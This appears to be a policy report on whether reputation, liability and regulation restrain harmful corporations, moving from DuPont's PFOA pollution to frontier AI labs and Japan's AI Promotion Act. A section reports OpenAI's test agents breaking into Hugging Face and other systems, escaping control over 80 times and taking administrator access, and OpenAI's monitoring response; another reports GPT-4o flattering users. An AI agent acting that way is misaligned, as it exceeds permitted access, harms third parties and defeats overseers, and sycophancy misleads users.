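The real chance was probably lower, because exposing DuPont depended on several strokes of luck. Farmers whose cattle had died beside a DuPont landfill found Robert Bilott through a family connection. He was a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies and knew what to look for. DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realizing that the company's servers kept them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people instead of sharing it out. If each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

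The 50% is only an illustration, and the truth might have come out some other way. One of 3M's employees took concerns about PFOA to the regulator, which led 3M to announce that it would phase the chemical out. But companies hid a lot in those years. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered a limited amnesty in 1991, chemical companies sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

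The 19% figure also excludes lost reputation. If managers put the chance of exposure at 6%, the incinerator would have paid for itself only if they expected a loss from exposure worth about $300 million in 1984. Lost reputation would have had to account for $200 million of that, equivalent to about $1.4 billion if the loss came in 2005.

Two other assumptions make the 19% approximate. The first is that the incinerator would run forever. If DuPont had shut it down when it stopped using PFOA in 2013, the break-even chance would have been about 15%. The second is that the incinerator would have removed all of DuPont's liability, although the plant had been polluting since 1951. Allowing for the earlier pollution would push the figure back up.

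The delay mattered more than any of this. The break-even chance would have been 7.4% if DuPont had paid ten years sooner, and about 3% if it had paid twenty years sooner.

### Why liability, regulation and reputation failed together

A country with three safeguards usually expects at least one to work. If each has a 70% chance of failing and they fail for unrelated reasons, all three fail about 34% of the time. If they all fail because the same fact is hidden, all three fail 70% of the time. At DuPont, the hidden fact was that PFOA was in the water and probably dangerous.

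Victims could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of. Regulators depended on DuPont to tell them about it, because the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped shape, presumed chemicals already in use were safe. When exposure near the plant exceeded DuPont's own limit of one part per billion, the company raised the limit to 150. The state official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consultancy DuPont hired to carry out the agreement.

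Reputation failed partly because the people responsible had gone. By the time serious press coverage began in 2003, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the coverage for the executives who had sent or received the key documents and found only the chief medical officer, whose department the business heads had overruled.

Social disgrace was powerful near the plant, but it fell on the people who complained. DuPont was the biggest employer, and the local press depended on its advertising. Fellow church members shunned the farming family, and diners walked out when the family entered a restaurant. National newspapers had less to fear from DuPont, but they covered the story only after lawsuits had produced documents they could safely quote. This supports Shapira's argument that reputation relies on facts from the legal system.

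Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because a wealthy company with an excellent reputation seemed unlikely to behave this way. This single case shows how the three safeguards can fail together, but not how often they do.

### Why thinly spread harm provokes little shame

The science panel estimated that PFOA doubled the risk of kidney cancer among the people most exposed. That added about 21 cases a year to the 21 that would have occurred anyway. The plant therefore caused about half of the cases, but nobody could tell which ones. At Bhopal, by contrast, the victims and the cause of their deaths were known, and the whole chemical industry lost public support.

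Individual residents also had little reason to investigate. The $369 million of harm, divided among 70,000 people, comes to about $5,300 each. The health study paid its participants $400 each, or roughly $26 million in all, before anyone had analyzed a blood sample. No resident would have spent $26 million to find out about a $5,300 loss. The study took place because a court case had pooled the residents' claims.

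Some possible harms from AI would be just as hard to notice. Suppose that using a chatbot raises a person's yearly chance of depression from 5% to 5.5%, and that ten million people use it. The chatbot would then cause 50,000 additional cases a year, hidden among 500,000 others. As customers, these people could leave, but none of them would know that the chatbot was to blame. A randomized trial would need roughly 31,000 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. The developer has usage records that would make this research easier but, like DuPont, may prefer not to do it.

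When criminals misuse a model, the victim and the harm are often obvious, but the model's role is not. A hospital hit by ransomware can see its locked files and the ransom demand, but not which model wrote the malicious code. The developer may have logs that show this, unless the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own computers.

A rare catastrophe would have an obvious cause but would come with little warning. A developer whose practices create a 1% yearly chance of disaster has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Its record would then look the same as a careful rival's, so customers could not reward the rival for being safer. After a disaster, the company's losses would be limited, and if the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish it.

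### Early warnings, insurers and the judgment of history

The public may not have to wait for a catastrophe, because near misses and published tests can reveal the danger years earlier. Earlier warning would be valuable. In the DuPont figures, cutting the delay by twenty years lowered the break-even chance from 19% to about 3%. AI is also easier for the public to test than PFOA was, because anyone with an account can probe a model that is on sale, while residents could not test their water for a chemical they did not know existed.

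This works less well for models that a company uses only internally, and for slow effects that short tests cannot reveal. The fear of punishment also discourages companies from testing. Shapira and Zingales argue that heavier penalties can make a company suppress more information, as DuPont did when its lawyers held workshops on what not to write down. A developer that publishes a worrying result suffers for it immediately, while one that never ran the test has nothing to publish. Near misses injure nobody, so they give customers little reason to leave, though a serious one might damage the reputation that developers share.

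Insurers could make a developer pay now for a disaster that might happen years later. If a developer bought $20 billion of cover against a disaster with a 1% yearly chance, the premium would be at least $200 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $100 million a year. But if the disaster would cause $5 trillion of harm, halving the risk would be worth $25 billion a year to everyone else. Commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout works for an AI insurance firm and regards the risk of human extinction as commercially uninsurable.

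Companies that could not pay for a disaster also have less reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm would spend 70% of the premium for full cover on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to improve safety only when insurers can observe how careful the company is. Otherwise, it makes the company less careful. Developers' precautions are hard for an insurer to judge, especially against a kind of disaster that has never happened.

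Trout thinks insurers could still do some good, but doubts that a suitable market will form without a government mandate. An earlier proposal, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), follows the example of nuclear power. It would make developers liable without proof of fault, up to a cap well above what they could pay on their own, and require them to carry insurance. Both proposals depend on law, because liability insurance pays out when a company owes damages, and a company does not owe damages to customers who leave in disgust.

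Trout has also come to doubt that limited assets are the main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and he considers the race for market share at least as important as limited assets. The $20 billion would also be easier to set aside now than when he wrote, since Anthropic had several times that on hand even before it went public. A multi-trillion-dollar disaster would still be far beyond any developer's means.

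Investors could in theory lower a company's share price as soon as a distant danger becomes known. But they discount the future as the company does, and they can lose no more than they invested. They also have no financial reason to factor the risk of extinction into the share price, because selling beforehand would leave them no better off than holding on.

A founder's concern for how history will judge them is corporate shame, not a financial loss. A person can care as much about disgrace in fifty years as about disgrace tomorrow, and that concern isn't limited by assets. But DuPont's leaders had reason to expect to be remembered kindly. When Richard Heckert, the company's vice chairman in 1984 and later its chief executive, died after the PFOA story had broken, The Wall Street Journal's obituary praised him for ending production of chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer.

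AI founders are much more famous than DuPont's managers were, and people are likely to remember their names if something goes badly wrong, so they have a stronger motive to be careful. But that motive depends on their own estimate of the danger, and Trout describes overconfidence as common in young industries full of start-ups. A founder who believes the risk is a tenth of its true size will give the threat of disgrace a tenth of the weight it deserves. One who thinks rivals are more reckless may even expect to be remembered well for racing them.

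### Duties that apply before the harm

Liability has the same main weaknesses as reputation. DuPont's largest payment came 33 years after the decision, and a court cannot collect more than a company has. Shavell noted that prison could deter people who would not be deterred by losing their assets. But prosecutors also usually act after the harm, and they cannot punish managers who have died.

Only duties that officials enforce before anyone is hurt avoid the delay. Suppose a company can save $2 billion by cutting a corner, and an inspector has a 50% chance of finding out this year. A penalty of just over $4 billion would deter the company. If the same 50% chance of exposure came only after 20 years, the penalty would have to exceed $27 billion. An inspector can also order the company to fix the problem, which works even if the possible harm is far greater than the company's assets.

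Such duties are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, as Shavell acknowledged. They also leave a company free to do too much of a dangerous activity, because it pays for the required precautions but not for the remaining risk. They need real enforcement too. The 1976 law required chemical companies to report substantial risks before they became disasters, but it relied on the companies to disclose what they knew.

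Shapira and Zingales suggest basing rules on how easily society could undo a mistake. Companies would have to prove that a chemical that never breaks down is safe before using it, while other chemicals could stay on the market until someone showed they were harmful. A similar distinction applies to AI, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. The idea is hard to carry out even in Europe, which has been more cautious about chemicals than the United States. Regulators there need substantial evidence before they can classify a chemical as persistent, and industry lobbying has held up proposed restrictions.

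## How frontier AI companies have responded to public criticism

Since 2024 several frontier labs have changed course after public criticism, sometimes within days. Their critics usually get the facts much sooner than DuPont's neighbours, who needed a lawsuit and several decades to learn what the company knew. Employees talk to reporters, anyone can try the products, and the press follows the industry closely. Most of the well-documented cases concern OpenAI, the best-known lab, so they are weaker evidence of how an obscure company would react.

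### OpenAI's silence clauses

Customers and investors depend on insiders to tell them about misconduct, but until 2024 OpenAI used its exit agreement to keep former employees quiet. In May of that year, the news site Vox revealed that the agreement forbade them ever to criticize the company or to admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all the shares they had already earned. Willison (2024) quoted Vox's estimate that these shares were probably worth millions of dollars.

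OpenAI changed its exit terms within a week of being criticized for them. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees on May 23 that it would not cancel their shares. It released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual, and said it would drop the clause from its exit papers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized. Senior executives had said they did not know about the terms, but Gizmodo noted that Kwon and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had reportedly signed some of the share provisions.

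Bloomberg's account traces the change to complaints from employees and mentions no lawsuit or regulator, so this is close to a case of reputational pressure alone. The demand was also easy to meet, since OpenAI was giving up a threat that it said it had never carried out against anyone's vested shares. The threat still mattered, because an employee with millions of dollars at stake has good reason not to mention a dangerous shortcut.

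### Google's late safety report

Google conceded less to its critics. On March 25, 2025, it let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model then available, without publishing anything about safety tests. At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and other companies had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain governments' role in the testing. No country enforced these promises.

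*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that on April 3 Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". A model card describes how a company built and tested a model. Six days later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the missing card as an apparent breach of Google's promises. According to the timeline, Google published a six-page card on April 16 but did not mention outside testers in it until April 28, when it added a reference without naming them.

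Google published the model card on April 16, within a week of the Fortune story, so the card looks like a response. But Google also moved the model from "experimental" to "preview" that day, and it might have published a card then anyway.

On August 29, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Google DeepMind that PauseAI published. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, with dates. Google replied the same day, saying it stood by its testing and was keeping its promises.

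Responding to the lawmakers, a Google spokesperson said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the outside testers of the company's models, including Gemini 2.5. Fortune had asked about this in April, but Google did not answer. The spokesperson's statement gave no dates, so readers could not tell whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 before or after its public release.

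Neither Nolan nor PauseAI reports that Google lost customers or faced legal action. A customer who wanted to leave over the issue would have found similar practices at other companies. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model".

### Users who wanted a warmer chatbot

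Consumers have also obtained quick changes, though some wanted fewer restrictions. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users excessively. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, reports that OpenAI reversed the update after a week of backlash. The reversal protected users, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can reinforce delusions.

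In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users objected that the new model lacked the old one's personality. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied their protest and found that some had built GPT-4o into their work, while others regarded it as a companion and felt grief and betrayal when it disappeared. In October Sam Altman promised a version that behaved more like GPT-4o for those who wanted it. He also said OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems that had led it to restrict ChatGPT, and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

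He may have been right about the new safeguards. But within six months, the same kind of pressure that had led OpenAI to withdraw an unsafe update was pushing it towards a less restricted product. This time users were objecting to a restriction rather than a danger, as Osaka's pachinko players had.

The pressure to protect children came from the legal system. A lawsuit filed in the summer of 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. According to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke to Altman and said in September that he was encouraged by what OpenAI had done since the lawsuit. Fourteen months later, Bonta sued OpenAI over a different problem.

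### The Pentagon contract and the campaign to cancel ChatGPT

The largest consumer protest against a frontier lab began on February 27, 2026. Anthropic had refused to sign a Pentagon contract that did not explicitly ban mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models in autonomous weapons. The Trump administration labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and hours later OpenAI agreed a deal reportedly worth at least $100 million. Officials had punished the more cautious company, so any pressure for caution had to come from the public and from staff.

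Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday and left nearly nine times as many one-star reviews, according to Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The QuitGPT campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, according to Farrant (2026) in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

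Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think the Pentagon deal was worth it. OpenAI amended the agreement on Monday, three days after making it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an internal memo in which Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The weekend's events don't show how much staff influenced OpenAI and how much customers did. Altman made the admission to staff, which suggests he was worried about them, though he must have known the memo would leak.

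The new wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys from companies. It also bars the National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies from using OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the amendment to OpenAI's Pentagon contract significantly improved its surveillance terms but did not address autonomous weapons. The contract still bars the system from independently directing a weapon only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need to carry the model on board. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled explanations raised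 further doubts. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned five days after the amendment. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that the limits on surveillance and lethal weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got".

The protesters wanted OpenAI to leave the contract, but it stayed. They did get tighter wording on domestic surveillance, the issue that affected them most directly because American users could be targets. In that respect, they were more like Namyang's customers than bystanders.

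### How long the boycott lasted

ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% between Friday and Saturday of the first weekend, but Lee also reports that they were only 2% below the previous week. Some of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip in work and study, so the 13% figure overstates the loss.

The amendment did not end the protest. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) found that ChatGPT uninstalls peaked in the week of March 9 to 15, at about three times their average. Futurism reported that they were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April. Those comparisons exaggerate the anger, because far more people had the app installed than a year earlier. In May, ChatGPT became the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users.

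Claude kept much of its gains. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading apps at 10% in March, up from about 4% in February. ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7%. By May, Claude had nearly 14% of the US market by Huang's broader measure, which includes web use. Claude led ChatGPT in daily downloads only from March 1 to 5, but the gap afterwards was much narrower than before.

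The Pentagon dispute probably accelerated a shift in chatbot use that was already under way. Claude's share of US daily users had roughly tripled over February, from about 1.5% (Apptopia, 2026). Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and it stayed in the top ten afterwards (Fortune, 2026). ChatGPT's share of daily users had also been falling, from almost 52% half a year earlier.

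The money at stake was modest. QuitGPT's 1.5 million supporters included people who only shared a boycott message, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Even if all 1.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year, OpenAI would have lost $360 million, which is comparable to a contract worth hundreds of millions.

Even so, this is the best evidence that a frontier lab can win customers by showing restraint, and it qualifies the earlier finding that rivals gain little from being safer. The restraint concerned surveillance and weapons, which the public understands without technical knowledge. Customers would find it harder to notice or reward a lab that tested its models for longer.

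### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face got in touch. The attack harmed a third party, and share-price studies suggest that this kind of harm costs a company little beyond its legal penalties.

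OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, then urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI agreed to something close to that. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI let investigators in within weeks, whereas DuPont's executives had put off a study until someone sued them.

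#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI also gave up much more than in any earlier episode. After the incident, it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. On August 18 it announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Сизов (2026) reported in the Ukrainian article *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

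After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised tighter isolation of its test systems and a monitor meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power. If that held for all of OpenAI's training, the same computers would do about a sixth less work. By November 18, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of models with access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

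OpenAI's representatives denied that the August measures were a direct response to the break-in. They attributed them to the hacking ability of the company's forthcoming model, Astra, and the general pace of progress. A company that expects lawsuits has reason to avoid linking its reforms to an accident. But the explanation is plausible, since Constantin reports that Astra had come close to the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's rules class as critical.

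OpenAI also had a selfish reason to act. In one incident described in California's complaint, agents gained administrator access to the company's key systems, including the one that stores its passwords. Any company would want to fix that even if the public never heard about it.

OpenAI was also under legal pressure before it announced the reforms. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general had written to Altman by August 4, two weeks before the announcement, telling the company to keep every record of the intrusion. Prosecutors and plaintiffs usually send such letters when they are considering a lawsuit. The reforms therefore cannot be credited to shame alone.

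#### What the lawsuits revealed

A public interest law group sued OpenAI in late September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI called the case meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company the same month and sued it on November 16. His office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

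The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000. The fines would be far larger if the court counted every user the company misled. The injunction is probably the greater threat to a company of this size.

The case has already made information about OpenAI's agents public. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also lists earlier intrusions, including one at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Customers who knew only about the Hugging Face incident might have thought it was an isolated accident. These disclosures support Shapira's argument that reputation draws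 on facts from legal proceedings. However, Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

In October OpenAI fired members of its safety team who had been involved in the investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI answered with a memo to staff and a public statement. Whatever the reason for the firings, the next employee asked to investigate an incident may be more cautious about what they write down.

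OpenAI has defended itself against California's suit by arguing that the state has singled it out over a problem every major lab faces. This argument has some support. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. But if the problem is common to the industry, customers gain little by leaving OpenAI over it, so OpenAI has less reason to fear losing them.

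#### Whether the break-in cost OpenAI revenue

OpenAI's growth appeared to stall later in the year. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The evidence does not support the view that the plateau was a penalty for the break-in.

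The timing is evidence against blaming the break-in for the flat period, which began about ten weeks after customers learned of the break-in on July 21. In between, Kitson reported in August that OpenAI was regaining ground among business customers. Its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

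Falling prices could also produce a plateau. After a 21% drop like the one Kharazian reported, a company has to sell 27% more usage to keep the same revenue from customers who pay by use.

The revenue figures are also unreliable. Newspapers widely reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion in September. Axios later explained, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that this number had counted sales through partners in full. Anyone who compared it with the later figure of $50 billion would wrongly conclude that revenue had collapsed after the break-in.

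The break-in may still have cost OpenAI money. Some businesses may have delayed contracts or demanded discounts, which would not be visible in the total. Researchers cannot settle the question with an event study while OpenAI remains private, though they could now run one if Anthropic had a similar incident.

### Scorecards and weakened promises

Individual episodes leave out the many company promises that aren't being publicly debated at the time. The broadest regular check on those promises is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade companies on 37 indicators. The institute campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI. The July 2026 edition covers evidence up to June 3, before the Hugging Face break-in.

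| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies that appeared in both editions, four did worse and only Meta did better. A change of half a grade could reflect the reviewers' mood, but there is no sign that public grading led the industry to improve. xAI, whose Grok chatbot had caused an international scandal with the images it generated, fell from fourth place to seventh.

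The grades reflect the panel's views, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Mistral, which publishes its models for anyone to download, told Axios that the method penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The grades are also based largely on what companies publish, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey.

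The three leading companies received their best grades, a B+ and two B−s, for sharing information. Their worst, two D+s and a D, were for existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping very powerful systems under control. Publishing a document is easy, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a system far more capable than its makers, so the low grades partly reflect an unsolved problem.

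The companies' retreat from earlier promises is more significant because it was voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts.

A lab that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, as a defender would argue, but that was equally true when the companies made the pledges and earned goodwill from them. If reputation worked as a substitute for law here, breaking a prominent safety promise should have hurt the company's business, but Claude's market share was rising in the same months.

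Over the same period, the four companies and xAI published fuller safety frameworks. The institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, but finds that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Companies therefore promised less where only their reputations were at stake, even as they wrote more about what the law would soon require.

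Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, and that more than half of them now took part, though there had been little interest at first. He has an obvious stake in believing this, and answering a survey takes little effort. One lab's embarrassment also had little effect on another's conduct. For example, two years after OpenAI released its former staff from their silence clauses, the institute reported that Meta was still actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

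### Which audiences moved companies, and on what

Employees had the most influence relative to their numbers. They got the silence clauses removed in six days, apparently without legal help, and joined the protest that changed the Pentagon contract in three days. A lab cannot easily replace experienced researchers, and its rivals would gladly hire them. But when employees objected to something as valuable to the lab as a military contract, they got new wording and then had to choose between staying and resigning.

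Consumers acted almost as fast, usually in response to things they could see, such as a chatbot's manner. The protest over GPT-4o showed that they do not consistently prefer safety. Business customers, who supply much of the revenue, do not appear as public critics in any of these episodes. They may have complained in private, where a large buyer has more leverage. There is also no public sign that investors asked for more caution.

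British legislators wrote to Google without any legal power behind them and received one sentence in reply. American state officials who could sue obtained a count of more than 80 incidents, and the costliest safety measures came while they were gathering evidence. OpenAI's own fear of its agents may have mattered as much as the officials' investigation.

These cases probably overstate the power of criticism, because complaints that companies ignore get less news coverage than those that end in an apology. Even when criticism worked, companies mostly agreed to rewrite a document or restore an earlier version of a product. OpenAI's halt to training is the only case here in which a lab gave up something as valuable as speed. OpenAI stopped only after its agents had broken into another company, whereas the abandoned pledges were meant to stop development before anything went wrong.

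## Japan's AI law without penalties and its revision

American state officials could subpoena OpenAI's records and take the company to court, but Japanese officials can only ask an AI company how it is handling a danger. Japan's parliament deliberately chose this arrangement in 2025, and the government now wants to change it.

### What the 2025 law allows

An expert panel set the direction for the law in December 2024. It worried that heavy regulation would hold back innovation, and advised the government to legislate only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). But the panel wanted the government to have a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information.

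The resulting law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, passed on May 28, 2025 and took full effect that September. Most of its 28 articles concern research, training, shared computing facilities and a strategy headquarters that the prime minister chairs. According to *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers, 2026), only Article 7 in substance addresses companies, and the Act contains no penalties.

Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. Universities and citizens only have to "endeavor" to cooperate, according to the English text in Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025). Companies therefore have a legal duty to cooperate, but the law sets no penalty for ignoring it.

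Under Article 16, the government collects information about AI, analyzes cases in which its wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and then gives companies guidance, advice and information "or take[s] other necessary measures". The article does not mention any power to enter a company's premises, compel it to hand over documents or order it to change a product.

According to Law.asia's *Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Japan*, the panel wanted the government to investigate serious infringements that had happened and those that were highly likely. Article 16 mentions only infringements that have occurred, though it also gives the government a general power to do research that helps promote AI. Neither provision clearly covers a dangerous test that hurt nobody.

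In December 2025, the government filled some of the gaps with guidelines issued under Article 13. They recommend matching precautions to the level of risk and managing a system's risks from development to use, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to assume that the lack of penalties in the Act means they have nothing to do. The advice is sensible, but it relies on companies caring about something other than the Act itself.

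### Whether officials can name a company

Many accounts describe the law as a naming-and-shaming law. In January 2025, officials said the bill would let the government publicly name businesses behind malicious uses of AI, but would not include penalties or orders to improve, according to Jiji Press' *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025). When the bill passed, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025) reported that it contained a naming provision.

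No article of the Act mentions publishing a company's name. The closest wording in the government's summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, is "guidance, advice and announcement to business operators and citizens". The government has the power to name companies only if the phrase "other necessary measures" in Article 16 is read to include it. Clifford Chance's *Japan's inaugural AI regulations* (2025) describes that phrase as broad enough to cover a wide range of actions.

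The reading is plausible, since officials evidently had naming companies in mind when they drafted the bill. But an explicit clause would have told companies what would lead to publication, what warning they would get and how they could object. Without one, companies cannot easily judge how likely they are to be named, and officials have reason to hesitate before naming anyone who might sue.

### The Grok images

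The Act's first prominent test came a few months after it took full effect. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly.

Grok gave its users the pictures they asked for, and the harm fell on the people shown in them, who were often strangers to both the users and xAI. Some customers wanted the harmful feature, much as gamblers wanted Osaka's pachinko parlours to stay open.

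On January 9, 2026, the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still use it to make abusive images. On January 14, it announced that Grok on X would stop letting anyone, including subscribers, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

Governments with the power to punish had acted between the two steps. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of January 10. On January 12 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an investigation the day of the company's second concession, and the European Commission opened one on January 26.

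Japan's main public step came on January 16, when Kimi Onoda, then the minister responsible for AI strategy, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards and that the government would consider every option if it did not. X had announced its main change two days earlier, so the public request cannot explain that decision, though Japanese officials may have pressed the company in private before then.

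Onoda named the company at a press conference. But the affair had been in the news worldwide for two weeks, so the announcement gave users and advertisers no new facts to act on.

It is harder to separate the effect of legal threats from that of public disgust, because both grew over the same two weeks. The second concession suggests that the law played some part. The ban on editing pictures applied everywhere, but the block on generating new ones varied with local law. A company acting purely out of shame would have had no reason to make that distinction.

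### What the working group found

In June 2026 the government drafted a revision of its AI plan that emphasized cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The plan the cabinet approved on July 14 commits the government to continual review of the AI Promotion Act and related rules.

A Cabinet Office working group began that review on October 28. Its seven members are three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Such a group seems unlikely to favour punishing companies, so its conclusions are stronger evidence of a practical problem than the same conclusions from campaigners would be.

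At the first meeting, members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not others, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's account of the official minutes, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One suggested that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Another noted that existing industry-specific laws regulate AI close to the point of use, which leaves its development and testing without rules.

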